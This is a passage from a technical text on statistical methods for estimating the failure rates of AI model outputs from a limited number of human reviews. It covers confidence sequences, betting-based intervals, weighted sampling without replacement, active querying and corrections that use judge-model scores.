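5. The best λ depends on p, but the smallest probability is random and λ must be fixed in advance. The proof therefore divides the possible values of R into bands, 1 to 2, 2 to 4 and so on up to r, and applies step 4 in each band. There are about log₂ r bands. Within a band, R is known only to within a factor of 2, which is why the exponent is s/2 instead of s.

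Consider a pool of 10,000 outputs and a floor of 0.05, so r = 20. If the smallest sampling probability reaches the floor, the 95% half-width for the pool mean is 0.22. The same argument gives 0.12 when the smallest probability is known in advance. If the smallest probability turns out to be 0.2, the half-width is 0.11. The advance limit r has little effect, since raising it to a million increases that half-width only to 0.12. The evaluator can't know R exactly, because some outputs with non-zero losses remain unlabelled, but can safely use the smallest probability over all outputs instead.

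### Factorized Active Querying

Factorized Active Querying, the method for which Wu and colleagues calculated the half-width of 1.57, changes its draw probabilities after every label. It is meant for evaluators who already have older models' results on the same questions.

The method first fits a factor model to this history. Each past model gets a short list of numbers u, roughly its skills, and each question gets a list v of the skills it requires. The predicted chance of a correct answer is

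1 / (1 + e^(−u·v)),

where u·v is the sum of the products of matching entries. For example, u = (1, −0.5) and v = (2, 1) give u·v = 1.5 and a chance of 82%. Wu and colleagues tried lists of 8 to 64 numbers and fitted them to whatever results were on record, so the history may have gaps.

For a new model, the questions keep their lists and u starts at the average of the past models. After each answer, the method revises u and its uncertainty about u, with larger changes after more surprising answers. It then predicts the new model's loss on every question again. If f_t(i) is the predicted loss on question i before draw t, the contribution of draw t is

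(1/N) Σ f_t(i) + (l(I_t) − f_t(I_t)) / (N q_t(I_t)),

and the estimate is the average of the n contributions. The first term is the predicted failure rate, and the second corrects it. Given the past, the correction averages the true failure rate minus the predicted one, so the estimate is unbiased at every fixed n even if the predictions are nonsense.

The method uses two scores to decide which items to draw. The first, √(f_t(i)(1 − f_t(i))), gives the smallest variance if the predictions are right. The second measures how much an answer would reduce the uncertainty about the model's overall accuracy, and it has more influence at the start and then fades out. The method can also make its early draws closer to uniform. It mixes in a uniform share τ to guarantee every item a minimum chance of being drawn, and τ = 0.05 worked well in most settings.

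The confidence interval is the usual normal one, so its 95% coverage is asymptotic. The proof uses a central limit theorem for martingales, which requires that the average variance per draw converge to a positive constant and that no single draw dominate the total. The uniform share ensures the second condition by limiting the weights. Neither condition requires the factor model to be correct.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on 4,400 models from a public leaderboard. The older half served as history and the newer 2,200 as test models, on MMLU-Pro and on a combined set of 9,574 questions from five other benchmarks. They measured the gain by an effective sample size, which here means the number of uniform draws that would give the same variance. (The ESS formula for judging weights is a different quantity.)

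| History available | Effective sample size, relative to uniform sampling |
|---|---|
| Complete | 4 to 5 times |
| Newest half of the past models removed | 3.3 to 3.6 times |
| None for this benchmark, question lists borrowed from MMLU-Pro | At most 1.32 times |

With complete history, 1,500 draws on MMLU-Pro were equivalent to 7,515 uniform draws. The gain over the strongest competing method was smaller, 1.8 to 2.4 times, although Wu and colleagues favoured the competing methods by choosing the best settings for them after seeing the results. With only 0.1% of the historical results recorded, the method kept a modest lead at all but the two largest budgets. An evaluator with no history and no other useful predictions can't expect any gain over uniform sampling.

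The history also has to resemble the new model for sampling to be most efficient. Wu and colleagues sorted the test models by how well the factor model predicted their answers before the first draw. In the worst-predicted quarter, where the factor model got 66% of the outcomes right, the effective sample size was 2.6 times that of uniform sampling. In the best-predicted quarter, where it got 80% right, the effective sample size was 5.4 times that of uniform sampling. Coverage was between 94.6% and 94.9% in every quarter, so poor predictions reduced efficiency but not validity.

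The method can draw the same question twice. To avoid repeats, Wu and colleagues tried skipping questions they had already asked while still dividing by the original q_t. This made the recorded probabilities wrong, and coverage fell well below 95% at moderate and large budgets, while the typical error improved little. Repeats waste more of the budget as it grows. Once the budget exceeded about 10% of the questions, a competing method that used the same predictions but went through the questions once, in a fixed order, eventually produced narrower intervals.

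### Stopping when the interval looks good

All these coverage figures are for budgets fixed in advance. They don't apply if an evaluator checks the interval as labels arrive and stops when it shows something interesting.

Suppose a model fails on exactly half of a pool, and an evaluator reviews outputs drawn uniformly from it. After n labels, the ordinary 95% interval is the observed failure rate plus or minus 0.98/√n, using the true standard deviation of 0.5. The evaluator checks this interval after 6, 9 and 12 labels and stops if it excludes 50%.

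| Labels | Failures that make the interval miss 50% | Chance of a miss at this check | Chance that the first miss is here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 or 6 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 9 | 0, 1, 8 or 9 | 3.9% | 2.3% |
| 12 | 0 to 2 or 10 to 12 | 3.9% | 1.6% |

Each check alone would be wrong less than 5% of the time, but the evaluator reports a wrong interval if any check is wrong, and the chance of that is 7.1%. The chance rises with more checks. For normally distributed estimates, at least one check is wrong in 14% of audits with five equally spaced checks and in 19% of audits with ten.

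*Always Valid Inference* (2015), on online experiments, notes that someone who keeps testing a true hypothesis and stops at the first significant result is certain to reject it eventually, so the error rate can reach 100%. The same problem affects intervals, because a test at the 5% level rejects a value when the 95% interval excludes it. In the paper's simulations with 10,000 observations, the error rate was more than twice the nominal rate even under a stopping rule that took statistical power into account. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys in which no effect existed and checked the results after every 10 respondents, from 100 to 2,500. Ordinary tests produced far too many false positives, while a method designed for repeated checks kept the false positive rate below 5%.

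Stopping when the interval is narrow enough can be just as bad. Suppose 5% of a pool fails and the evaluator stops as soon as the normal half-width is below 3 points, checking from the 30th label onwards. With probability 0.95^30, or 21%, the first 30 labels contain no failures. The interval then has zero width, so the evaluator stops and reports a failure rate of 0%. An evaluator who committed to 200 labels, roughly the number needed for that precision, would almost never see a sample without failures.

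Extending an audit causes the same problem as stopping it early. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an analyst who collects more data because the interval is inconclusive. The final sample size then depends on the data, so the ordinary interval is no longer valid.

An evaluator who plans a fixed number of checks can keep the guarantee by dividing δ among them. Splitting δ = 0.05 equally across ten checks gives each one 0.005 and makes Hoeffding's intervals 27% wider. Beygelzimer and colleagues cover every sample size at once by giving sample size n a share δ/(n(n + 1)), since these shares add up to δ.

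### Confidence sequences and Ville's inequality

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals C_1, C_2, … that satisfies

P(θ lies in C_t for every t) ≥ 1 − δ.

An ordinary interval C_t is only guaranteed to contain θ with probability at least 1 − δ for each t separately. The intervals of a confidence sequence all contain θ simultaneously with high probability, so the evaluator may stop at any time and for any reason, or continue after planning to stop.

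Most constructions rely on Ville's inequality, published in 1939. If a martingale starts at 1 and never becomes negative, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The martingale can be pictured as the wealth of a player in a fair game who stops on first reaching 1/δ or at a deadline. Because the game is fair, the player's average wealth on stopping is still 1. Wealth is never negative, so if the player reached 1/δ with probability above δ, the average would be more than 1. This argument works for every deadline, so the bound covers all times at once, whereas Markov's inequality gives it for one fixed time. The bound also holds for games that lose money on average.

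Hoeffding's proof can therefore yield a confidence sequence with very little extra work. For uniform draws, the product of the factors exp(λ(l(I_t) − θ) − λ²/8) is the wealth in such a losing game. Using Ville's inequality in place of Markov's gives an interval around the average loss with half-width

ln(2/δ)/(λt) + λ/8

after t labels. The evaluator has to choose λ in advance. The table uses the λ that is best for 1,200 labels and gives 95% half-widths in percentage points.

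| Labels | Hoeffding, sample size fixed in advance | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.6 | 25.5 |
| 300 | 7.8 | 9.8 |
| 600 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| 1,200 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 2,400 | 2.8 | 2.9 |

An evaluator who expects to need about 1,200 labels can check the results after each one without widening the interval at 1,200, but the interval will be wide if the audit stops after only 100.

### Betting against a failure rate

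Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, get narrower intervals by replacing the losing game with an exactly fair one. For every possible failure rate m, the evaluator plays an imaginary game that is fair if m is the true rate. The wealth after t labels is

K_t(m) = (1 + λ_1(X_1 − m)) × … × (1 + λ_t(X_t − m)),

where each X_s lies between 0 and 1 and averages θ given the past. The bet λ_s must be predictable and lie between −1/(1 − m) and 1/m, which keeps the wealth from becoming negative. A positive bet makes money when losses are higher than m.

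The confidence sequence excludes every m for which the wealth has reached 1/δ. If m = θ, each factor averages 1 given the past, so the wealth is a martingale (the game is fair) and reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. For δ = 0.05, the sequence excludes the true value only if the wealth grows 20-fold, which happens with probability at most 5%. If m is wrong, good bets make the wealth grow and eventually exclude m.

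*Gambling-Based Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Vectors* (Ryu and Wornell, 2024) describes the same game as a race between two horses. In a test of a 20% failure rate, "failure" pays 5 dollars per dollar staked and "good" pays 1.25, which are fair odds if the rate is 20%. An evaluator who suspects a higher rate might put 60% of the money on "failure" and 40% on "good". A failure then multiplies the wealth by 0.6 × 5 = 3, and a good output multiplies it by 0.4 × 1.25 = 0.5. At a true rate of 20%, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1. This split corresponds to λ = 2.5 in the formula, half the largest bet allowed.

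The table plays four rounds against three candidate rates, always with λ = 1/(2m). A good output halves the wealth in every game.

| Round | Label | Wealth, m = 10% | Wealth, m = 20% | Wealth, m = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failure | 5.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Failure | 30.3 | 9 | 2.3 |
| 3 | Good | 15.1 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4 | Failure | 83.2 | 13.5 | 1.7 |

The wealth against 10% passes 20 in the second round, so the evaluator excludes that rate. The rate stays excluded when the wealth falls to 15.1 in the third round, because Ville's inequality limits the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20. The other two rates remain possible. If the true rate were 20%, the wealth against it would reach 20 within four rounds only if the first three labels were all failures, which has a 0.8% chance of happening.

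Solving for m shows that four rounds exclude every rate up to 17.1%. Hoeffding's one-sided bound, with the sample size fixed at four in advance, excludes rates only up to 13.8%. For a two-sided interval, the evaluator bets half the starting money on losses above m and half on losses below it, and excludes m when either half has grown 40-fold. With the same four labels and equally bold bets, the interval runs from 13.1% to 99.7%.

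Any predictable betting rule keeps the coverage guarantee, but a poor one leaves the interval wide. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas recommend bets of size

√(2 ln(2/δ) / (V_{t−1} t ln(t + 1))),

capped at a half or three quarters of the largest bet allowed, where V_{t−1} is a variance estimate from the earlier labels. The bets are larger when the losses vary little and become smaller as labels accumulate. In their simulations, the resulting intervals were much narrower than earlier ones based on Hoeffding's or empirical Bernstein inequalities when the variance was low. There is no simple formula for the two ends, so a program tries a fine grid of values for m.

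The betting game requires only that each term have expected value θ given the past, so it also works with importance weights and a sampling rule that learns. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use the game to build a version of Factorized Active Querying that allows review to stop at any time. However, low draw probabilities force smaller bets, and uniform sampling sometimes did better than the adaptive rules. *CELEUS* (2026) also builds its intervals by betting, but it never reviews an item twice. It reached its target precision with 54% to 62% fewer labels than competing methods.

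## What changes when the pool is finite and nothing is reviewed twice?

Drawing with replacement can send the same output to a reviewer twice, which wastes a label. Its error bounds also don't depend on the size of the pool, so 800 reviews give the same margin of error whether the pool holds a thousand outputs or a million. Sampling without replacement gets more information from each label, but the estimate needs a different formula when the draws are weighted.

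### Uniform reviews without repeats

Hoeffding proved that his inequality still holds when the evaluator draws outputs uniformly without replacement. Bardenet and Maillard (2013) restate the reason in *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement*. The expected value of any continuous convex function of the sum of the sampled losses is no larger without replacement than with it. The exponential in Hoeffding's proof is continuous and convex, so the rest of the proof still applies.

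The result is valid but wasteful when the evaluator reviews much of the pool. Serfling showed in 1974 that n in the exponent can become n/(1 − (n−1)/N), which gives the half-width

√((1 − (n−1)/N) ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

The gain comes from draws offsetting one another. If the early draws find unusually many failures, the remaining outputs contain fewer, and later draws make up part of the difference. The surprise of a draw is its loss minus the average loss of the outputs unreviewed just before it. In Serfling's proof, the surprise of draw t is multiplied by (N−n)/(N−t) in the final total. With 800 of 1,000 outputs reviewed, this multiplier rises from about a fifth for the first draw to one for the last. Hoeffding's lemma limits each surprise as before, but the squared multipliers add up to at most n(1 − (n−1)/N) instead of n.

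The table gives 95% half-widths in percentage points for a pool of 1,000.

| Reviews | Hoeffding | With Serfling's correction | Reviews that Hoeffding would need for the same width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.6 | 12.9 | 111 |
| 800 | 4.8 | 2.2 | 3,980 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 0.14 | 1,000,000 |

The last row should be zero, since a full review leaves nothing to estimate. Bardenet and Maillard fix this by replacing the factor with (1 − n/N)(1 + 1/n) when n is more than half of N. At 800 reviews the change is too small to see.

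For planning, the correction matters mostly in small pools. By Hoeffding's inequality, a margin of 5 points at 95% confidence takes 738 reviews. The correction lowers that to 688 in a pool of 10,000 and to 425 in a pool of 1,000.

The same paper has a bound that covers every sample size from n upwards at once. After 100 reviews of the 1,000 outputs, the half-width is again 12.9 points, and with 95% probability the current average and all later ones are within that distance of the truth. An evaluator who finds 100 reviews inconclusive can therefore continue and stop at any point, though this margin doesn't shrink with more reviews.

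Bardenet and Maillard also prove variance-sensitive versions. With a sample standard deviation σ̂, the one-sided margin is

σ̂ √(2ρ ln(1/δ) / n) + 4.45 ln(1/δ) / n

for losses between 0 and 1, where ρ is the finite-pool factor and the bound fails with probability at most 5δ. The factor reduces only the first term. For 800 reviews of 1,000 outputs with a 5% failure rate, the two-sided 95% half-width is 4.1 points, almost twice Serfling's 2.2. If the evaluator knew the true variance, the corresponding bound would give 1.9. The empirical version needs larger samples: with 10,000 reviews from a pool of 100,000 it gives 0.9 points, compared with 1.3 from Serfling's.

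### Weighted draws from the outputs that remain

Now suppose that draw t picks from the N − t + 1 unreviewed outputs with unequal probabilities q_t(i), which add up to 1 over those outputs. The evaluator already knows the losses of the reviewed outputs and has to estimate only the rest. One weighted draw does that:

a_t = (1/N) (sum of the losses already known) + l(I_t) / (N q_t(I_t)).

Given everything before step t, the expected value of the last term is the sum of the unreviewed losses divided by N. Adding the sum of the known losses divided by N gives the pool mean θ, so the expected value of a_t is θ. The selection probabilities can depend on earlier labels, as long as they are fixed before each draw and are positive for every unreviewed output.

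After n draws the evaluator has n such estimates. Any average of them is also right on average if its weights are fixed in advance. Equal weights are the simplest choice, but a later estimate contains more known losses and leaves less to chance. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, therefore give a_t the weight

c_t = N(N−n) / ((N−t)(N−t+1)),

which grows with t, and divide the total by n. Collecting the terms that contain the same loss turns the result into (1/n) Σ v_t l(I_t), with

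v_t = 1 + ((N−n)/(N−t)) × (1/((N−t+1) q_t(I_t)) − 1).

They call this the levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE. Under uniform draws, every v_t equals 1, so LURE is the plain average. The weights also approach 1 as the reviews use up the pool. Equal weighting of the a_t has neither property. With 800 uniform draws from 1,000 outputs, it would multiply the first loss by 1.80 and the last by 0.20 only because of their order.

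LURE's weights can be checked by hand for a pool of four outputs with one failure. The evaluator plans two reviews and, because an automatic check has flagged the failure, makes it three times as likely to be drawn as each of the other outputs. The first draw picks the failure with probability 3/6 = 0.5. If it picks a good output, the second draw picks the failure with probability 3/5 = 0.6. LURE gives the failure the weight 1 + (2/3)(1/(4 × 0.5) − 1) = 2/3 if it is drawn first and 1/(3 × 0.6) = 5/9 if it is drawn second.

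| Failure comes up | Chance | a_1 | a_2 | LURE | With-replacement formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the first draw | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.25 |
| On the second draw | 0.3 | 0 | 0.417 | 0.278 | 0.208 |
| Never | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |

LURE's typical error here is 12.7 percentage points. Equal weighting of a_1 and a_2 gives 14.4, and two uniform reviews give 25.

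A concentration bound follows if every remaining output keeps a draw probability of at least τ/(N−t+1), which is τ times its share under uniform sampling. The random part of a_t then lies between 0 and (N−t+1)/(Nτ). Multiplying by c_t gives a range of (N−n)/((N−t)τ), which is Serfling's multiplier divided by τ. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality therefore gives Serfling's half-width divided by τ, for any predictable rule and any n fixed in advance. With τ = 0.5 and a pool of 1,000, the half-width is 25.8 points after 100 reviews and 4.3 after 800.

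LURE is the weighted estimate used in active testing, including the language-model experiments of Berrada and colleagues. Farquhar and colleagues originally tested it by estimating the loss of fixed models. It removed the bias each time, but its precision depended on the draw probabilities. It varied widely on a toy regression problem with poorly chosen probabilities, but no more than the biased raw average on an unbalanced version of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

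### How a with-replacement formula goes wrong

The last column of the table averages l(I_t)/(N q_t(I_t)) and leaves out the losses already known. Its second term estimates only the losses that remain in the pool, so it is too low on average whenever the first draw has removed a failure. Good selection makes this worse because it removes failures early. Even with uniform draws, the formula averages 12% after 800 draws from a pool of 1,000 with a true failure rate of 20%. The estimate varies little after that many draws, so an interval built around it would almost always miss the true rate.

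Another mistake is to skip repeats but keep the old probabilities. In the four-output pool, an evaluator might draw from the original probabilities until a new output appears. The failure's true probability on the second draw is then 0.6, but it is still recorded as 0.5, so a_2 averages 0.275 instead of 0.25. Factorized Active Querying lost much of its coverage in a test that skipped repeated questions this way.

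The Horvitz–Thompson estimate is also hard to use here, because it needs each output's overall inclusion probability, and the with-replacement formula 1 − (1−q)^n no longer gives it. For the flagged failure, the formula gives 0.75, while the true value is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. Calculating the true probabilities requires summing over all possible orders of selection, and if the selection rule learns from labels, the probabilities also depend on labels the evaluator hasn't seen.

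### Pro-Active Inference without repeats

In October 2026 the authors of Factorized Active Querying published a version that avoids these mistakes. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, add predictions to the one-step estimate. With f_t(i) again standing for the predicted loss, step t contributes

(1/N) (known losses + predicted losses of the rest) + (l(I_t) − f_t(I_t)) / (N q_t(I_t)).

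The estimate is the plain average of the n contributions. Equal weights work nearly as well as LURE's at ordinary budgets, because the gain from LURE's weights becomes noticeable only when the reviews cover a large part of the pool.

As in the with-replacement version, the estimate is unbiased at every n, but the confidence interval's coverage is guaranteed only asymptotically. The earlier conditions still apply, with each remaining output now needing a probability of at least τ/(N−t+1) of being selected at step t. The new proof also assumes that the reviewed share of the pool converges to a limit below 1 as the pool and the number of labels grow, and that the fourth powers of the weighted prediction errors have bounded averages.

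At moderate budgets the first variance estimate tended to come out too small. It subtracts a squared difference that involves the unknown θ, for which it substitutes the running estimate. The running estimate's own error inflates that square, so the formula subtracts too much. Wu and colleagues add a correction

(1/n) Σ_s ζ_s² (1/s² + 1/(s+1)² + … + 1/(n−1)²),

where ζ_s is the weighted prediction error at step s and s runs from 1 to n − 1. Early steps count most because they affect every later running estimate. If the weighted errors are of similar size throughout, the correction adds about 5% of their average square after 100 labels and less than 1% after 1,000.

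The paper also compares one-at-a-time draws with separate coin flips, in the idealised case where both sample in proportion to the true size of the prediction errors. When there are few labels relative to the pool, coin flips have about 1/(1 − b²) times the variance of one-at-a-time draws, where b is the sum of the signed errors divided by the sum of their absolute values. If the errors cancel, the two methods are equally good. If most have the same sign, with b = 0.6, coin flips have 1.56 times the variance, because the random number of reviews moves the whole correction up or down.

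### Where simpler methods won

Wu and colleagues tested the method on eight pools with known answers, using budgets from 2.5% to 25% of each pool and a uniform share of one half. Its competitors were

- uniform sampling without predictions;
- prediction-powered inference, which corrects the same predictions with uniformly chosen labels;
- sequential active inference, which goes through the pool in a fixed order and flips a weighted coin for each item;
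- *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, which combines its steps with LURE's weights and, in this comparison, corrected with the initial predictions throughout.

On seven pools every method's coverage was close to 95%. The table compares precision on those seven.

| Competitor | Pro-Active Inference more precise | Competitor more precise |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | Incomes, protein structure, two sets of language-model benchmarks, malware | HIV drug screening, Pew survey on scams |
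| Prediction-powered inference | Incomes, protein structure, both benchmark sets | Malware, HIV, Pew |
| Sequential active inference | All except HIV, at 9 or 10 of the 10 budgets | HIV, at 7 of the 10 budgets |
| Prediction-Powered Active Testing | Incomes, protein structure, both benchmark sets, at 8 to 10 of the 10 budgets | Malware, HIV, Pew |

The new version was also consistently more precise than its with-replacement predecessor on both benchmark sets.

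Pro-Active Inference may have lost to prediction-powered inference on malware, HIV and Pew because it retrained its predictor after every label. On those pools, the first update made the predictions worse on average. The method uses the updated predictions both to choose items and to correct the estimate, so worse predictions harm both steps. When Wu and colleagues froze the predictor, the method overtook prediction-powered inference on all three pools. On incomes and the benchmarks, where updates had helped, freezing the predictor made the method fall behind. An evaluator with a small budget and an untested updating rule has good reason to keep the predictor fixed.

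The eighth pool contained 142,404 card transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent. When 2.5% of the transactions were labelled, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate in only 64.6% of runs for Pro-Active Inference, 82.0% for the sequential method and 63.4% for Prediction-Powered Active Testing. The figure was 92.1% for both uniform sampling and prediction-powered inference.

Wu and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from the frauds the predictor missed, 39 of which it had rated less than 1% likely to be fraudulent. A transaction at the floor has about a 1.25% chance of review at this budget. If all 39 were at the floor, 61% of runs would include none of them, and in such a run both the estimate and its estimated variance tend to be too low. The estimate is still unbiased here, so only the normal approximation fails.

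### A guarantee at any sample size: risk-limiting financial audits

Financial auditors face the same problem with money attached. A company reports N transactions, and checking one reveals what fraction of its value the company misstated. Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, construct confidence sequences for the misstated share of the total,

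θ = Σ h_i l_i,

where h_i is transaction i's share of the reported value and l_i its misstated fraction. With equal shares, this is the pool mean. The auditor may change the draw probabilities after every label and stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough, and the coverage holds at any sample size.

The method plays the betting game from the previous section against every candidate value m, with one change. Each label removes a known amount of misstatement from the pool, so the game concerns only what is left. If m is the true total, the remaining misstatement before draw t is

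r_t(m) = m − Σ_{s<t} h(I_s) l(I_s).

The weighted label Z_t = h(I_t) l(I_t) / q_t(I_t) averages exactly r_t(m) when m is true, so the wealth

W_t(m) = W_{t−1}(m) × (1 + λ_t (Z_t − r_t(m)))

comes from a fair game. As before, the sequence excludes each m for which the wealth reaches 1/δ.

If ten outputs have equal value, the candidate m = 20% means that two of them are failures. If the first three uniform draws find one failure, the candidate implies one failure among the remaining seven, so a fair bet on the next draw uses a failure probability of 1/7 rather than 1/5. Finding a third failure would rule out the candidate.

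Even without betting, the total misstatement is certain to lie between the amount already found and that amount plus the full value of everything unchecked. Suppose 40 large transactions are each worth 100 times as much as each of 160 small ones. The large ones hold 96% of the money, so checking them fixes the total misstatement to within 3.8 percentage points. Shekhar and colleagues intersect these limits with the betting interval, which doesn't lower the confidence level. The certain limits help much less when outputs have equal value. In a uniform review of 1,000 outputs, they become narrower than Serfling's interval only when seven or fewer outputs remain unchecked.

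With no predictions available, the auditor samples each unchecked transaction with probability proportional to its value. Every label then has the same weight, h(I_t)/q_t(I_t), which equals the share of value still unchecked. This gives Z_t the smallest worst-case range and so allows the largest bets. When all outputs in the pool are equally important, this sampling rule is uniform sampling.

Shekhar and colleagues simulated sets of 200 transactions, with either a few large ones and many small ones or the reverse. Misstatements were concentrated in either the large or the small transactions. They aimed for a 95% confidence interval at most 5 points wide. Drawing by value required fewer checks than drawing uniformly, especially when a few transactions held most of the money. Without the certain limits, uniform drawing required checking all 200. In every set-up, the betting intervals were narrower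 than confidence sequences with simple formulas based on Hoeffding's or the empirical Bernstein inequality.

### Using predictions in an audit

An auditor with predicted misstatements S_i could draw transactions in proportion to h_i S_i, but this requires a known limit on how wrong the predictions are. Z_t now contains the ratio l_i/S_i, which is very large when a transaction predicted to be almost correct is wholly misstated. Bets against high totals must be small enough to withstand the largest possible Z_t, so without a limit the auditor can hardly bet, and the upper end of the interval stays high.

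Shekhar and colleagues assume that every ratio S_i/l_i lies between 1 − a and 1 + a for a known a. In simulations with a = 0.1, drawing by predicted misstatement beat drawing by value. The assumption is hard to meet for pass-or-fail verdicts, since a predictor within 10% of every loss would already identify which outputs fail. A propensity floor is more practical. If a share τ of each draw follows value alone, Z_t can't exceed the unchecked share of value divided by τ, however bad the predictions are.

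When the predictions' accuracy is unknown, the paper's method draws items by value and uses the predictions as a control variate, a term with mean zero that cancels part of the noise. The term is the drawn item's prediction minus the average prediction under q_t, multiplied by a factor β_t estimated from earlier draws. Because β_t is set before each draw, the term keeps its mean of zero and the interval stays valid for any predictions. In the simulations, closely correlated predictions considerably reduced the number of checks, and the estimated β_t kept uninformative ones from having much effect.

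A test on house sales in King County, Washington, gave similar results. The prices were real, but a model had generated the misstatements, so the test provides little evidence about how predictable real accounting errors are. In pools of 250 sales, the saving from the control variate was larger when the correlation between predictions and misstatements was 0.82 than when it was 0.71.

Two extensions also suit the review of model outputs. Reviewers can work in batches, with the wealth updated once per batch. If someone corrects each error when it is found, subtracting the misstatement found so far from both ends of the interval gives an interval for the misstatement that remains.

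### What a finite pool does not tell about future outputs

Every interval so far is for the pool mean. If the target is instead the population mean μ, the error of an estimate θ̂ has two parts:

θ̂ − μ = (θ̂ − θ) + (θ − μ).

Review error comes from reviewing only some of the pool, and pool error comes from the pool itself being a sample. The table shows the standard deviation of both, in percentage points, for uniform reviews of a random pool of 1,000 outputs from a source with a 20% failure rate.

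| Reviews | Review error | Pool error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.8 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| 800 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The square of the total error is the sum of the squares of the review error and the pool error. Reviewing every output in the pool removes the review error but does not change the pool error.

Under uniform sampling, the total margin of error depends only on the number of reviews, because the reviewed outputs are a random sample from the source. Hoeffding's original inequality therefore applies directly to μ, and Serfling's correction is not valid here. Even reviewing all 1,000 outputs leaves a guaranteed 95% margin of 4.3 points for future outputs.

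Weighted reviews require separate margins for the review and the pool. One option is to allot half of δ to each. For LURE with τ = 0.5 and 800 reviews out of 1,000, each margin is then 4.7 points, for a total of 9.4 points at 95% confidence. This guarantee holds at that sample size without any approximation.

Wu and colleagues get a narrower interval by adding variances instead of margins. If σ̂² is the estimated variance per review and ŝ² the estimated variance of single losses in the population, their 95% interval is

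θ̂ ± 1.96 √((σ̂² + (n/N) ŝ²) / n).

For losses of 0 and 1, ŝ² is θ̂(1 − θ̂), so the wider interval needs no extra labels. Its coverage is again asymptotic.

The pool error falls as the pool size N grows, and enlarging the pool requires more model outputs but no more labels. In the earlier example, a check flags 10% of outputs, the overall failure rate is 6.8%, and 200 labels are assigned by Neyman allocation. With a pool of 1,000, the review error is 1.06 points and the total error for future outputs is 1.33. With a pool of 10,000, the review error rises to 1.23 because the labels cover less of the pool, but the total error falls to 1.25. When outputs are easy to generate, the evaluator should make the pool much larger than the number of labels.

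All of this assumes that the pool is a random sample from the source whose future outputs matter. A benchmark of hand-written questions is not a sample of what users will ask, and last month's traffic is not a sample of next month's if usage changes. The pool error formula doesn't cover the difference between the pool and those future outputs, and reviewing more outputs or enlarging the pool from the same source wouldn't reveal it.

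## How much can automatic scores reduce the reviews needed?

So far, automatic scores have mainly been used to choose which outputs people review. They can also be part of the estimate itself, like the predictions in Factorized Active Querying. If a judge model scores every output in the pool, its average score gives an initial estimate of the failure rate, and the reviews are needed only to estimate the error in it. The number of reviews this saves depends on how closely the scores follow the human verdicts, and it is often smaller than the judge's accuracy suggests.

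### The correction step

Let f_i be the automatic score of output i, expressed as a predicted loss between 0 and 1, and let f̄ be its average over the whole pool. The evaluator adds the weighted average of the errors found in review:

f̄ + (1/N) Σ s_i (l_i − f_i) / π_i,

where s_i is again 1 for a reviewed output and 0 otherwise. Since s_i averages π_i, the second term averages θ − f̄ and the whole estimate averages θ, however bad the scores are. The proof requires only that the scores don't depend on which outputs the evaluator selects or on their labels.

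Bad scores do raise the variance, so it can be better to apply only part of the correction. Let θ̂ be the weighted estimate from the labels alone, and let f̂ be the same weighted estimate calculated from the reviewed outputs' scores. The difference C = f̂ − f̄ averages zero, so it can serve as a control variate, as in the financial audits. For any fixed coefficient λ the estimate

θ̂ − λC

is unbiased. Setting λ = 1 gives the formula above, and λ = 0 ignores the scores. The variance is

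Var(θ̂) − 2λ Cov(θ̂, C) + λ² Var(C).

This is a quadratic in λ with its minimum at λ = Cov(θ̂, C)/Var(C), where it equals (1 − ρ²) Var(θ̂). Here ρ is the correlation between θ̂ and C.

Suppose 200 uniform reviews find 44 failures, a rate of 22%. The judge flags 24% of the reviewed outputs but 20% of the pool, so flagged outputs are overrepresented in the sample. With λ = 0.5, the evaluator subtracts half of the four-point excess and reports a failure rate of 20%.

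Under uniform draws, ρ is the correlation between losses and scores across the pool. With coin flips or unequal weights, ρ can be quite different from that correlation. In the ten-output pool from the first section, the success-rate estimate had a variance of 0.2825, and subtracting the estimated failure rate from 1 instead reduced the variance to 0.0425. This is a correction with λ = 1 and a predicted success of 1 for every output. The constant score doesn't distinguish between outputs, yet ρ is 0.93 because C measures how far the random total weight is from its expected value.

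### Two judges compared

Suppose 20% of the outputs in a pool fail, and two judges each flag 20% of the outputs, one much more accurately than the other. The table shows variances relative to the variance without scores, assuming uniform draws with replacement.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Failures flagged | 60% | 92% |
| Good outputs flagged | 10% | 2% |
| Agreement with human verdicts | 84% | 96.8% |
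| Correlation ρ | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Variance with λ = 1 | 100% | 20% |
| Variance with the best λ | 75% | 19% |
| Reviews that match 200 without scores | 150 | 38 |

The weak judge agrees with people on 84% of outputs but reduces the number of reviews needed by only a quarter. Much of that agreement would occur by chance, since a judge that flagged a random fifth of the pool would agree with people on 68% of outputs. With the full correction (λ = 1), the weak judge doesn't reduce the number of reviews needed.

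If the target is the population mean instead of the pool mean, the saving also depends on how many outputs the judge scores. Suppose n* reviews would be enough without scores. In the formula that Kim derives from the estimate's large-sample variance, the required number n satisfies

N/n* = 1 + (N/n − 1)(1 − ρ²).

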